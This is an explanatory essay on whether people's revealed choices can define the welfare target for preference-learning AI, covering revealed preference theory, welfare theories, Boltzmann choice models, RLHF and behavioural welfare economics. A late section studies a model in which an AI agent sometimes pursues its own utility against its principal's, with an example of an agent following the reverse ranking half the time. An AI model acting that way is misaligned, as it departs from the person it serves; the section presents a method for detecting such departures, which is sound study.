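# Can Revealed Choices Define the Welfare Target for AI Systems That Learn Human Preferences?

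## What choice, preference and welfare mean, and how machines learn from choices

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do and then acts on the inference. Recommender systems, which pick the films or articles a user sees next, work this way. So do several methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. Since the 1930s, economists have similarly inferred people's preferences from their purchases. Many of them then treat the satisfaction of a person's preferences as her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. Philosophers and economists have disputed that step for decades, and the same dispute applies to any AI system that uses people's choices to decide what it should do for them.

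Suppose a television assistant offers Ruth the same two programs every evening, an episode of a crime series and a documentary about the sea. Over ten evenings, she picks the series eight times and the documentary twice. On some of those eight evenings, her brother, who follows the series, is visiting. On others, she is tired and takes whatever comes first on the screen. An engineer might program the assistant to offer what Ruth prefers on the eleventh evening, but "prefers" has three meanings here.

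As a description of choice, "Ruth prefers the series" means that she tends to pick it when both programmes are on offer, and the ten evenings are enough to show that. As a claim about motive, it is about why she pressed the button. The record doesn't show whether she likes the series better, wanted to please her brother, or was too tired to scroll. As a claim about welfare, it means that an evening with the series is better for her than an evening with the documentary. All three claims can be true together, but Ruth might also pick the series out of politeness, or pick it eagerly and sleep badly afterwards.

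In ordinary speech, people move easily between these meanings. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, borrows an example from Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics. Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. One can naturally say either that she preferred wine and drank water anyway, or that, given the promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo explains this by distinguishing "behavioural" preference, which includes everything that moves a person to act, such as Jill's promise, from "genuine" preference, which includes only what attracts or repels her. People who go to the dentist behaviourally prefer to go, but most of them genuinely prefer to stay at home. Since behavioural preference counts every motive, a person by definition always chooses what she most prefers in that sense. Jill's promise is also the kind of reason the economist Amartya Sen had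 in mind when he wrote of commitment, by which he meant acting for a reason other than one's own expected welfare.

Economists often use a single preference ordering to describe a person's behaviour, represent her welfare and summarise her idea of what should be done. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that nothing guarantees one ordering can do all three.

### Revealed preference

Economists before the twentieth century largely assumed that people pursue pleasure, so preferring one thing to another meant getting more pleasure from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately and that social scientists should therefore use only rankings. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further, proposing "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference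 in terms of choice, without mentioning mental states.

If Ruth picks the series on an evening when she could have had the documentary, then in Samuelson's terms she has revealed a preference for the series over the documentary. His consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out her picking the documentary on another evening when the series is available. (Versions of the axiom that allow for ties let her do so if both options count as acceptable to her on both evenings.) The axiom doesn't restrict what she likes, so a person who always picks the duller programme still satisfies it.

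Ruth's choices, split eight evenings to two, break the axiom. An economist could still treat them as consistent by assuming she is indifferent between the programmes, or by describing the options more finely, so that "the series after a long day" and "the series on a free evening" count as different options. But the more finely the options are described, the less any choice reveals about the next one.

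Samuelson's own examples concerned shoppers, whose options depend on prices, as Ruth's depend on the screen. Suppose that in March bread costs £1 a loaf and cheese £2 a piece, and a shopper with £6 buys four loaves and one cheese. In April bread costs £2 and cheese £1, and she has £9. She could buy her March basket again for exactly £9, but she buys two loaves and five cheeses instead. This doesn't contradict her choice in March, when the new basket would have cost £12. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted a way to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. The purchases show that she chose the April basket when she could have had the March one. To conclude that she is better off with it, we also need the premise that getting what one chooses makes one's life go better.

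Later theorists made the test stronger and more practical. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces this work from Samuelson to Sydney Afriat, who in 1967 considered a researcher with only a finite list of prices and purchases. Afriat proved that some utility function (a rule that gives each basket a number, higher for baskets the buyer prefers) accounts for all the purchases if and only if they contain no contradictory loops, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and then C when A would have cost less. The theorem is about consistency and does not establish whose good the numbers measure. For example, if a carer shops every week from her patient's consistent list, her purchases pass the test, but the utility function describes the patient's tastes.

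Most economists did not follow Samuelson in removing the mind from preference. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that "revealed preference" covers a broad programme of several quite different theories. The main disagreement is about what the ranking is. Behaviourists treat it as a compact record of a pattern of choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a choice can be a clue to a preference but never the preference itself. They point out that many choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. If Ruth starts the documentary because she thinks it lasts twenty minutes, and it lasts two hours, her choice does not show that she wanted to watch for two hours. People also have preferences about things they can never choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

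### Three accounts of well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of what makes a life go well into the standard three groups: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, judged a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On his view, the better programme for Ruth is the one that gives her more pleasure in total, after subtracting the pain of the bad night's sleep. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give someone the experience of writing a great novel for as long as she stayed plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

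Desire theories, or preference-satisfaction accounts, hold that a person is better off to the extent that what she prefers comes about. On this view, a person in the experience machine who wanted to write a novel has not got what she wanted, because she has not written one. The usual versions require that the preferred thing happen, but not that the person feel satisfied. The simplest version, which few philosophers defend, counts every preference as it stands, including one that rests on ignorance or a fit of temper. Refined versions count only the preferences that a person would have with better information or clearer thought.

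Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if they bring her no pleasure and satisfy none of her desires. A documentary that taught Ruth something could then be better for her than the series she would rather have watched. Critics find this élitist. Defenders can reply that autonomy, or living one's own life reflectively, may itself be on the list, and that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it on them.

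Desire theories owe much of their current standing to economics. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare across people, whereas economists can observe choices, rank the preferences behind them and put prices on them. Economists could therefore use one ranking of a person's preferences for two purposes, as *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* describes. Positive economics uses the ranking to explain what she chooses, and welfare economics aims to help her move up it. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) observes that philosophers and welfare economists still commonly assume that choices reliably reveal preferences. Fanciullo suspects that measurability may be the only motive for the traditional view, and ease of measurement is a poor reason to think a theory of welfare is true.

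The three families often agree about cases. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both say that Ruth does best with the series, but the hedonist thinks it is good for her because she enjoys it, and the desire theorist because she wants it. An assistant could choose well by both standards for months, but could not do so on an evening when Ruth wanted one programme and would have enjoyed a different one.

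### From choices to a reward function

A learning system needs numbers. The usual form is a reward function, a score for outcomes or actions that the system infers from behaviour or tries to maximise. To get from choices to scores it needs an assumption about how people choose, and the weak axiom is too strict for the purpose, because real people, like Ruth, vary from one evening to the next. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common substitute in machine learning, a model of noisy choice called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics. It makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to the exponential of that option's expected utility:

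$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(c))$$

U(c) is the expected utility of choosing c, and β, sometimes called the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow utility. If β is zero, the person picks at random. As β grows without limit, her chance of picking the best option approaches one. In between, she usually picks the better option, but she errs more often when the options are close in utility.

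For two options, dividing one probability by the other removes the unknown constant of proportionality:

$$\frac{P(\text{series})}{P(\text{documentary})} = \exp\big(\beta\,[\,U(\text{series}) - U(\text{documentary})\,]\big)$$

Ruth chose the series 80% of the time and the documentary 20%, so the left-hand side is 4. Taking logarithms shows that β times the utility lead of the series is ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, the series leads by 1.39. If β is 2, it leads by only 0.69. Both values of β predict the same behaviour, but if β is 1, Ruth cares more about the difference and acts on it less reliably than if β is 2. So even here, the learner has to assume something about her rationality before it can infer how strongly she prefers the series.

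The utilities also have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction the same, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Choice data of this kind therefore cannot be used to distinguish a choice between two delightful evenings from a choice between two dreary ones. Fanciullo gives the example of a person who would rather undergo ten minutes of torture than twenty, but does not become better off simply by getting the ten. A learner that recorded her choice would correctly score ten minutes above twenty, but the higher score would not mean that the ten minutes benefited her.

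The Boltzmann rule also assumes that adding an option to the menu, the set of options from which a person chooses, doesn't change the odds between the existing options. Suppose the assistant adds a second crime series that Ruth likes exactly as much as the first. The rule keeps the odds between either series and the documentary at four to one, so it now predicts 44% for each series and 11% for the documentary. But if Ruth first decides between crime and the sea, and only then picks a title, she will still watch the documentary on 20% of evenings.

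Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report several justifications for the rule. One is that it spreads probability as evenly as the observed behaviour allows, and so adds as little as possible to the data. Another treats it as a model of limited effort, in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best. Their main objection is that people often depart from the best choice systematically. Ruth's habit of taking whatever comes first on the screen, for example, won't average out over many evenings as random slips would. If the assistant usually lists the series first, the rule will lead it to overestimate how much she likes the series.

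Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of reasoning to whole courses of action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total reward over time. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. The learner takes a candidate function, calculates how probable the observed actions would be if the person were approximately maximising its total over time, and adjusts the candidate to make those actions more probable. Because rewards are summed over time, when Ruth spends three minutes typing a title into a search box, the learner can explain the typing by the reward from the programme that follows, without giving typing any reward of its own. In versions that use the Boltzmann rule, U(c) stands for the total reward she can expect after taking action c, and the same question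 about β arises at every step.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons instead. A person sees two outputs of a model, such as two answers to the same question, and marks the one she prefers. The learner fits a reward function whose scores make those verdicts probable, commonly with a two-option rule like the one above. With β fixed at 1, if raters choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, a function that matches that rate will score A about 1.39 higher than B. The function can also score outputs that nobody has compared, so engineers can use it to train the model to produce outputs that score highly. But while Ruth picks an evening that she will then live through, a rater judges a piece of text, and somebody else may be the one who relies on the model's answers. The score reflects whatever the rater paid attention to, which might be accuracy or a confident tone.

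### From choice to target

The television assistant can now reason from Ruth's choice to what it should offer her. Ruth chose the series, so she prefers it. She prefers it, so it is better for her. Her welfare is the target, meaning what the designers want the system to promote or respect, so the assistant should offer her more of the series. Each step needs a premise from outside the data. Inferring preference from choice requires an account of how motives lead to behaviour, such as the Boltzmann rule. Inferring welfare from preference requires a theory of well-being, or at least the factual claim that people tend to want what is good for them. Choosing the target is a moral matter, since designers may think the assistant should respect Ruth's wishes even when doing so makes her worse off, or should also give some weight to her brother's evening.

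Some accounts of alignment leave out welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the thesis that a system aligned with a single person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. A designer can hold this thesis because she believes that satisfied preferences make a life go well, or because she thinks that people have a claim to get their way in their own affairs, whether or not it benefits them. The reward function would be the same in either case, but evidence that people regularly choose badly would trouble only the designer whose reason was welfare.

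Choice can enter this reasoning as evidence of welfare or as the definition of it. If choice is evidence, Ruth's eight evenings support the conclusion that the series is good for her, much as a thermometer reading supports a claim about the weather. Such evidence is usually good but can be distorted, as a reading is when the thermometer has been left in the sun. If choice defines welfare, the series being better for her just means that she chooses it, and there is no further fact about her welfare that her choice could misrepresent.

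The definitional claim requires that the links from choice to preference and from preference to welfare both hold by definition, and that "preference" keep the same meaning throughout. Samuelson's 1938 proposal supplies the first link, and a preference-satisfaction theory supplies the second. Fanciullo argues that no single sense of "preference" works for both. Behavioural preference matches choice by definition, but satisfying it may leave a person no better off, as when Jill gets her water but not the wine. Genuine preference is closely tied to welfare, but people act against it when they get up for an early meeting. He also claims that the tie between choice and genuine preference is too weak for choice even to count as evidence, which seems too strong. With dentists and early meetings, anyone can see that duty or prudence is influencing the choice. Ruth's choice on a free evening, when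 she is alone and rested, is surely better evidence of what attracts her than her choice beside her brother.

The two readings give the assistant different standards of success. If choice defines welfare, a system that correctly predicted everything Ruth would choose would know all there is to know about her good. If choice is only evidence of welfare, the system could predict every choice and still offer her the wrong programme every night. Suppose that on the eleventh evening Ruth says she wishes she had watched the documentary more often. A strict behaviourist can treat the remark as one more piece of behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes, and add it to the record of the previous ten evenings. A designer who takes choices as evidence can treat it as Ruth's report on her own mind, and as evidence against that record. The designer still has to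 decide how much weight to give it, because people also misjudge their own feelings, and a single remark may be no better a guide than eight evenings of pressing the button.

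## The view that choice itself sets the standard

A designer could give Ruth's remark no independent weight and let her choices settle what the assistant should offer. One practical reason is that the assistant can count her choices, while nobody can directly measure how good an evening was for her. Past choices can also convey what someone wants better than her own instructions do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested how well two AI agents predicted a subject's later choices when one was given 13 of the subject's earlier choices and the other a prompt the subject had written. The agent given choices predicted better for about half the subjects and the agent given the prompt for a quarter, with the rest tied. Because the experiment measured only prediction, it supports using choices to communicate preferences but doesn't show whether satisfying those preferences did anyone good.

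The economist Douglas Bernheim makes the fullest case for choice as a standard. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), he argued that the obvious alternative, asking people how happy they are, has a problem because people may not use the rating scale consistently. A person who rates her happiness from one to seven has to decide for herself what a four means, and she may decide differently after her life changes. Bernheim (2016) gives the example of people with colostomies, who report being about as happy as everyone else but are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation. They may have adjusted their ratings to a new normal.

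He also describes Norma, who says at a party that she would be happier with wine but takes a soda because she has to drive home. She thinks she is better off with the soda. On his reading, her choice reflects something she cares about that her word "happy" leaves out. Fanciullo took the almost identical case of Jill's glass of water to show the opposite, that a person can choose what she most prefers, all motives counted, and be no better off.

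Relying on Ruth's choices also means the designer doesn't have to decide how she should live. If she knows what both programmes are like and picks the series, an expert who thinks documentaries are better for her has a different idea of a good evening. Bernheim sees no objective ground for preferring the expert's idea, since it is Ruth's life and only she has direct access to how it feels. The designer also doesn't have to choose between hedonism and an objective list, because Ruth's choices will reflect what she cares about, whether that is pleasure or learning.

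### Revealing well-being and deferring to choice

These arguments support two different positions. The first is that choices reveal well-being, which exists independently of them. Bernheim rejected this in 2008 because many different accounts of what benefits a person fit the same choices. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had already raised this difficulty, even for people whose choices are consistent. Bernheim instead adopted the second position, which defines welfare as choice and argues separately that public policy should defer to people's choices. He took two justifications from Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that people are likely to be happier the more they get what they would choose, or alternatively that it is simply good for them to be able to have what they would choose.

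Little's first justification is instrumental, and Bernheim develops it in several ways. Choice may be an imperfect proxy for well-being but still the best available. It may be especially reliable when someone always picks A over B and nobody can get her to do otherwise without misleading, confusing or coercing her. Or, as John Stuart Mill argued, a society may do better by respecting choices than by letting officials second-guess them. Mill's argument carries over easily to a company that runs a television assistant, since a company allowed to overrule its users may do so in its own interest. But all of these arguments assume that well-being is something other than choice, so they support deference only as a general policy, which can be wrong in particular cases.

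The second justification is that choices deserve respect because they are choices. Bernheim finds support for it in Robert Nozick, who treated self-determination as a right and not as a means. This would make choice itself the standard for what others owe Ruth. But she may have every right to watch until two in the morning and still be worse off at work because of it. A designer who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to make Ruth's choices the target, but hasn't yet shown that the target is her welfare.

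By 2016, Bernheim had changed his mind on some points, and his later argument links choice more closely to well-being. He doubts that people have a finished ranking of options or feel a single sensation of overall well-being. At one moment he might be troubled about money, pleased with his work, enjoying a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, without combining these feelings into an overall judgment. He forms that judgment only when he has to, for example to make a choice. If so, there is no earlier judgment for his choice to misrepresent. Answering a survey also requires an overall judgment, but Bernheim thinks that people form it for the right purpose when they choose, because Norma, like an adviser, is trying to pick what will benefit her.

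That last step depends on the factual premise that people choose in order to benefit themselves, which Sen's idea of commitment contradicts. If the premise is false, the total that Norma works out might be a judgement about what she owes her brother. Even if it is true, choice is again evidence, though of a judgement that the person forms in choosing. Bernheim comes closest to the definitional view when he discusses Norman, who never orders salad. He imagines an economist who claims that Norman really prefers salad and is ruled by habit. Bernheim rejects the idea that Norman would be better off with salad by Norman's own judgement if no setting would get him to order it.

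The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference on different grounds in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). Critics had objected that the theory needs mental states because economists cannot say what a person chose between without knowing what she believed. Ruth's choice of documentary, for example, could be described as a choice of two hours about the sea or of the twenty minutes she expected. Thoma accepts that economists must take some account of the chooser's mind when they describe her options. She argues that they can still treat preference itself as a pattern in behaviour and keep their usual methods. If she is right, economists can continue to explain and predict what people choose without a theory of their motives. But this notion of preference is useful for prediction because it ignores the differences between politeness, duty and fatigue. Those differences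 matter to whether Ruth is better off, so a defence of the explanatory method does not settle whether choice sets the standard for welfare.

### The Bernheim–Rangel ranking

A standard based on choice has to deal with people who choose inconsistently. *Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to do this without first explaining the inconsistency. *Which choices merit deference?* (Ferreira, 2022) sets out their method formally.

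A choice situation is a menu A together with an ancillary condition d. An ancillary condition is any feature of the setting that may affect what the person picks but that the planner does not regard as mattering in itself, such as the order of a list or the option marked as the default. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, point out that standard economics assumes such conditions make no difference. Their method instead records what the person is willing to choose from each menu under each condition, written C(A, d). It then ranks x above y, written xP\*y, if she never chooses y when x is available:

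$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y \notin C(A,d)\ \text{ for every } (A,d) \text{ with } x,y \in A$$

Suppose the assistant adds a quiz repeat to Ruth's two programmes and records what she picks when rested and when tired.

| Menu | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Series, documentary | Documentary | Series |
| Series, quiz | Series | Series |
| Documentary, quiz | Documentary | Documentary |
| All three | Documentary | Series |

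Ruth never picks the quiz when the series or the documentary is on offer, so both rank above it. The series and the documentary are not ranked against each other, because she picks each at least once when the other is available. By this standard, the assistant makes her better off if it replaces the quiz with either one. If it replaces the series with the documentary, the standard doesn't determine whether she is better or worse off.

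Having no verdict is different from indifference. Suppose Ruth, when tired, would need £3 to switch from the series to the documentary. If she were indifferent, the documentary plus £1 would beat the series. Under the Bernheim–Rangel rule, the series and the documentary plus £1 remain unranked, because Ruth would still turn down the offer when tired. Bernheim thinks it is right to leave such gaps. If the least Norman will accept for two football tickets is always between $50 and $60, depending on how he is asked, then using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him, and his choices don't support a more exact figure.

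The ranking also cannot contain loops. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. Ruth would then never pick any of the three when all are on offer, because each has another ranked above it, yet she has to pick one. Every menu therefore has at least one option that no other option on it outranks. Bernheim proves that no other rule meets three conditions together: it must contain no loops, it must rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it must never rank another available option above the one the person chose. A rule that put the documentary above the series would break the last condition, because Ruth's tired choices would then count as mistakes.

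More data can weaken the ranking, a criticism Ferreira repeats from Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant. A new choice that goes the other way can remove a comparison, and no later choice can restore it. This would be a serious problem for a recommender system with years of data on Ruth. Under the Boltzmann rule from machine learning, every programme has some chance of being picked, so a long enough record would show her picking each programme over every other, and no programme would rank above another. The engineer could ignore picks below a certain frequency, but would then be treating some of Ruth's choices as slips, which the ranking was supposed to avoid.

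How much this matters depends on the question. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied 401(k) plans, the American workplace pensions in which employees often stay with the contribution rate their employer sets as the default. The best default depended surprisingly little on which choices count. Employees act as if opting out were extremely burdensome, but might not under other conditions, so the choices counted affect how large the burden appears. But only people who opt out bear it, and they are mostly the ones who act as if it is small.

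### Excluding choices that rest on misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel also allow the analyst to remove some choices before building the ranking. Bernheim's clearest example is an American visitor to London who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. Nobody would conclude that he preferred to be hit. Bernheim finds it circular to say, as is usual, that the visitor chose against his true preferences, because the economist is supposed to learn those preferences from choices that are not mistaken.

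Bernheim himself counts a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with information available to her, and she would choose a different option if she understood them properly. Suppose Norma has looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but now misremembers the pears as bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box. Bernheim would drop that choice from the data because her judgement about the boxes is wrong, even though her judgement about fruit is sound. If she liked pears more than apples, he would keep it, because she would still pick the yellow box if she remembered what was in it.

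To find such cases, the analyst needs evidence beyond choices. If Norma opens the box and says only that she wishes she had picked the other one, she may just have changed her mind, but if she says she thought her box held bananas, she has identified a misunderstanding. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi applied the same idea to finance. Ten dollars growing at 6% a day for 15 days comes to about $24, so someone who cares only about the money should pay the same for that investment as for a promise of $24 in 15 days. If a buyer values them differently and also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has reason to drop the choice about the investment and keep the one about the promise.

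Whether Ruth's tired choices count depends on why she picks the series when tired. Suppose the screen gives the documentary's length as 50 minutes, she misreads it as two hours, and she would pick the documentary if she had read it correctly. Her tired choices are then excluded, the documentary ranks above the series, and the gap closes. If she knows how long it is and wants something easier, both choices still count, because being tired is not a misunderstanding and Bernheim doesn't assume that people judge better when they are calm. Economists often treat a strong pull towards immediate rewards as a bias. Bernheim replies that many cultures value living in the moment, and he suspects that successful workaholics may be recommending their own habits to everyone else.

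Ruth's record of choices can't justify the exclusion, because it contains both informed and uninformed choices and nothing in it ranks one kind above the other. The assistant could ask her which kind should count, but her answer would be another choice, made while tired or rested, informed or misinformed, and someone would then have to decide whether it counted.

A defender of choice can give a better answer by using Thoma's concession. Norma thought she was choosing bananas over apples, so ignoring her choice of box doesn't overrule any choice between apples and pears. Likewise, the pedestrian chose to cross a road that seemed empty. This answer seems right as far as it goes, and it requires no theory of the good life. But it does require the principle that people should get what they thought they were choosing rather than what they actually picked, and that principle can't be derived from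 a record of choices. Bernheim also needs to defend counting a choice as a mistake only when the chooser had access to the correct information. If Norma had no way of knowing that the yellow box held pears, her choice would not count as a mistake, though she would be just as disappointed. Once mistaken choices are excluded, the standard is correctly informed choice, which is close to the corrected preferences that other theorists favour. But it corrects much less than most of those theorists do, and it doesn't force the remaining choices into a single ordering.

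Ferreira proposes that the person decide which choices count. He calls a choice confirmed if she says, at the time of the evaluation, that she would want herself to repeat it. His example is Norah, who chooses an apple a week in advance but takes a Snickers bar when the time comes. The Bernheim–Rangel rule without exclusions does not rank the two snacks. A rule that counts only deliberate choices would probably rank the apple higher. If Norah later says she would want to take the Snickers in both situations, Ferreira ranks the Snickers higher.

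He argues that confirmed choices track the preferences people endorse as good for them, and that they capture parts of well-being such as living by one's values and avoiding regret. He also argues that they respect a person's sovereignty better, because respecting her means respecting the choices she wants respected. He would use confirmed choices to direct nudges only at people who disown their behaviour, such as smokers who want to quit. He treats these choices as evidence of what people judge good for themselves, and acknowledges that the evidence is fallible.

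Confirmation is a statement about a choice, so it brings back some of the problems that led Bernheim to distrust self-reports. Ferreira accepts that the report should be honest, informed, reflective and stable across trivial changes of setting, and those requirements also come from outside the choices. Confirmation also does not always produce a ranking. If Ruth says on Sunday morning that she would want the documentary when rested and the series when tired, she has confirmed both choices without ranking them.

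### Testing whether an AI agent follows its principal

Revealed preference can also be applied to the assistant's own choices. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI agent that chooses on behalf of a person, its principal, and asks whose preferences its choices reflect. In his model, the agent follows the principal with probability α, which he calls compliance, and otherwise follows a utility function of its own:

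$$p(x,S)=\alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{u(S)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{v(S)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent picks x from menu S. The principal's utilities are u and the agent's are v, and u(S) and v(S) are their sums over the menu. Each fraction is a Luce rule, which is the Boltzmann rule with the exponentials already taken. Alignment is the similarity of u and v. It differs from compliance because an agent with quite different utilities can still behave well if α is close to one. A small drop in α could then do a lot of damage. If u and v match, α makes no difference.

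A single Luce rule keeps the odds between two options fixed when the menu changes, but a mixture of two different Luce rules generally does not. The method relies on that difference. In one of Suleymanov's examples, the analyst sees both parties choose among x, y and z, and then between x and y alone.

| | Person picks x | Person picks y | Agent picks x | Agent picks y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z available | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
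| Only x and y available | 3/5 | 2/5 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

The person's odds between x and y stay at three to two. The agent's move from even to seven to eight when z disappears, so the agent is neither fully compliant nor fully aligned. To measure the shift, Suleymanov multiplies the agent's probability of x on the long menu by its probability of y on the short one, and subtracts the product with x and y swapped:

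$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{8}{15}-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{7}{15}=\tfrac{1}{45}$$

He then repeats the calculation with one probability from the agent and one from the person, in both arrangements, and adds the results to get 2/45. The ratio of the two figures is α, here one half. Subtracting the person's share from the agent's choices leaves utilities for x, y and z in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3. The person's are 3 to 2 to 1, so the agent is pursuing the reverse of her ranking half the time.

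An analyst who sees both sets of choices can identify α exactly, and both utility functions up to scale, if the two sets differ. If they are identical, the analyst cannot distinguish full alignment from full compliance. An analyst who sees only the agent's choices can almost always recover the two utility functions if there are at least four options and the odds shift between menus, but cannot tell which function belongs to whom. For example, an agent that follows its principal three-quarters of the time produces the same data as one that follows her a quarter of the time with the two functions swapped.

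These results assume that the person and the agent acting alone both follow Luce rules, that α is the same for every menu, and that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. Ordinary behavior could violate the first assumption. Suppose Ruth follows one Luce rule when rested and another when tired, and her assistant copies her perfectly. The assistant's choices then have exactly the form of Suleymanov's mixture, and an analyst who saw only those choices could mistake the rule Ruth follows when tired for the assistant's own. An analyst who also had Ruth's choices would notice that her odds of choosing one option over another change with the menu, and would know that the model did not fit her.

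Even where the model fits, u describes what the principal tends to choose. Suleymanov writes that lower compliance can have large effects on the principal's welfare, but that follows only if u also measures her welfare. Someone who delegates her shopping or viewing will want to know whether the agent does what she would have done, so fidelity is worth testing in its own right. But if Ruth usually starts another episode at midnight and regrets it at work, a fully compliant assistant will start the episode for her just as often. An assistant that suggested going to bed instead would count as less compliant, even on nights when that left her better off.

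## The view that choice is evidence of preferences that must be corrected

Shakespeare's Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is only drugged, and he would have waited for her to wake up if he had known. Someone who infers preferences from choices alone would have to conclude that Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet. Hausman uses this example in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* to argue that a choice reveals a preference only in combination with the chooser's beliefs.

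Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, treats a preference as a ranking in a person's mind that, like Fanciullo's behavioural preference, reflects every motive. He uses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala to show how beliefs can hide that ranking. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. A restaurant app that logged the two visits would record the same choice for both men, even though their preferences are opposite.

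Thoma would include Tony's belief in the description of the option, as "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio is closed". Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then made different choices, and that nobody can tell by watching what either of them chose. The analyst has to find out what Tony believes, and evidence about beliefs depends on assumptions about wants. Even taking Tony's word assumes that he wants to tell the truth. Hausman concedes that economists might leave the study of beliefs to others. The designer of an AI assistant can't leave it to others, because nobody gives the assistant a list of its user's beliefs.

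A record of choices is also a poor guide to new options unless it shows why the person chose as she did. In Hausman's voting example, someone's earlier choice between two candidates helps predict her next vote only if it is evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers. Similarly, if a shop stops selling Ruth's usual biscuits, her assistant can find a good replacement only if it can tell whether she bought them for the taste or the price.

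### Preference as evidence of welfare

Knowing what Ruth prefers still doesn't settle what is good for her. Hausman imagines Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win the Senate even though she rightly believes the result won't affect her interests. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because preferences are not always self-interested and people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them. They still think preferences can be evidence of welfare. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, explains that Hausman takes a person's choices as such evidence when she has true beliefs about her options, judges competently what is good for her, and is choosing for her own good.

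Suppose Ruth has an assistant that learns from her purchases and orders her shopping. She buys the same green tea every week and drinks it at bedtime, believing it contains no caffeine, so the first condition fails. If the assistant takes the weekly purchase as a sign that the tea is good for her, it will keep ordering something that keeps her awake. The assistant could correct the mistake by telling her about the caffeine and seeing whether she still wants the tea.

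A mattress is a harder case. Ruth may know its price, its size and what it is made of, and still not know which mattress will suit her back after a month. She has the facts but lacks the competence to judge. More facts won't help much, so the assistant would do better to give weight to how she sleeps during a trial period.

The third condition fails when Ruth buys nut-free biscuits for a nephew with an allergy. She knows what she is buying and judges well, but she is choosing for his good, so the assistant would be wrong to conclude that nut-free biscuits are better for her. Hersch also counts weakness of will as a failure of this condition, as when a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her lights another cigarette.

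To check these conditions, the assistant needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks this can come, without any philosophical theory, from platitudes such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch's charitable explanation for still looking at choices is that an analyst can use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. For example, if Ruth reliably picks food that she enjoys and that agrees with her, the assistant has some reason to trust her choice between two unfamiliar soups.

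Hersch objects that the same reasoning supports other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction or figures on health. When these conflict with choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to follow the choices. Sarch (2015) similarly argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of well-being, or the best available. Neither objection shows that choices are worthless as evidence. If Ruth keeps buying the tea while her sleep gets worse, the conflict gives the assistant a reason to check what she believes about the tea. But if she knows about the caffeine, judges well and is choosing for herself, the account doesn't determine whether the assistant should go by her purchases or her sleep.

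### Corrected preferences as the definition of welfare

Defenders of refined desire theories make the stronger claim that a person's welfare consists in satisfying her corrected preferences. The economist John Harsanyi argued for this in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He started from the principle, which he called preference autonomy, that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone is her own wants and preferences. He accepted that people can want things that are bad for them, but thought this could only mean that what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

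Harsanyi therefore separated manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Unlike Bernheim, he would discount the choices Ruth makes when tired if she would choose differently with a clearer head.

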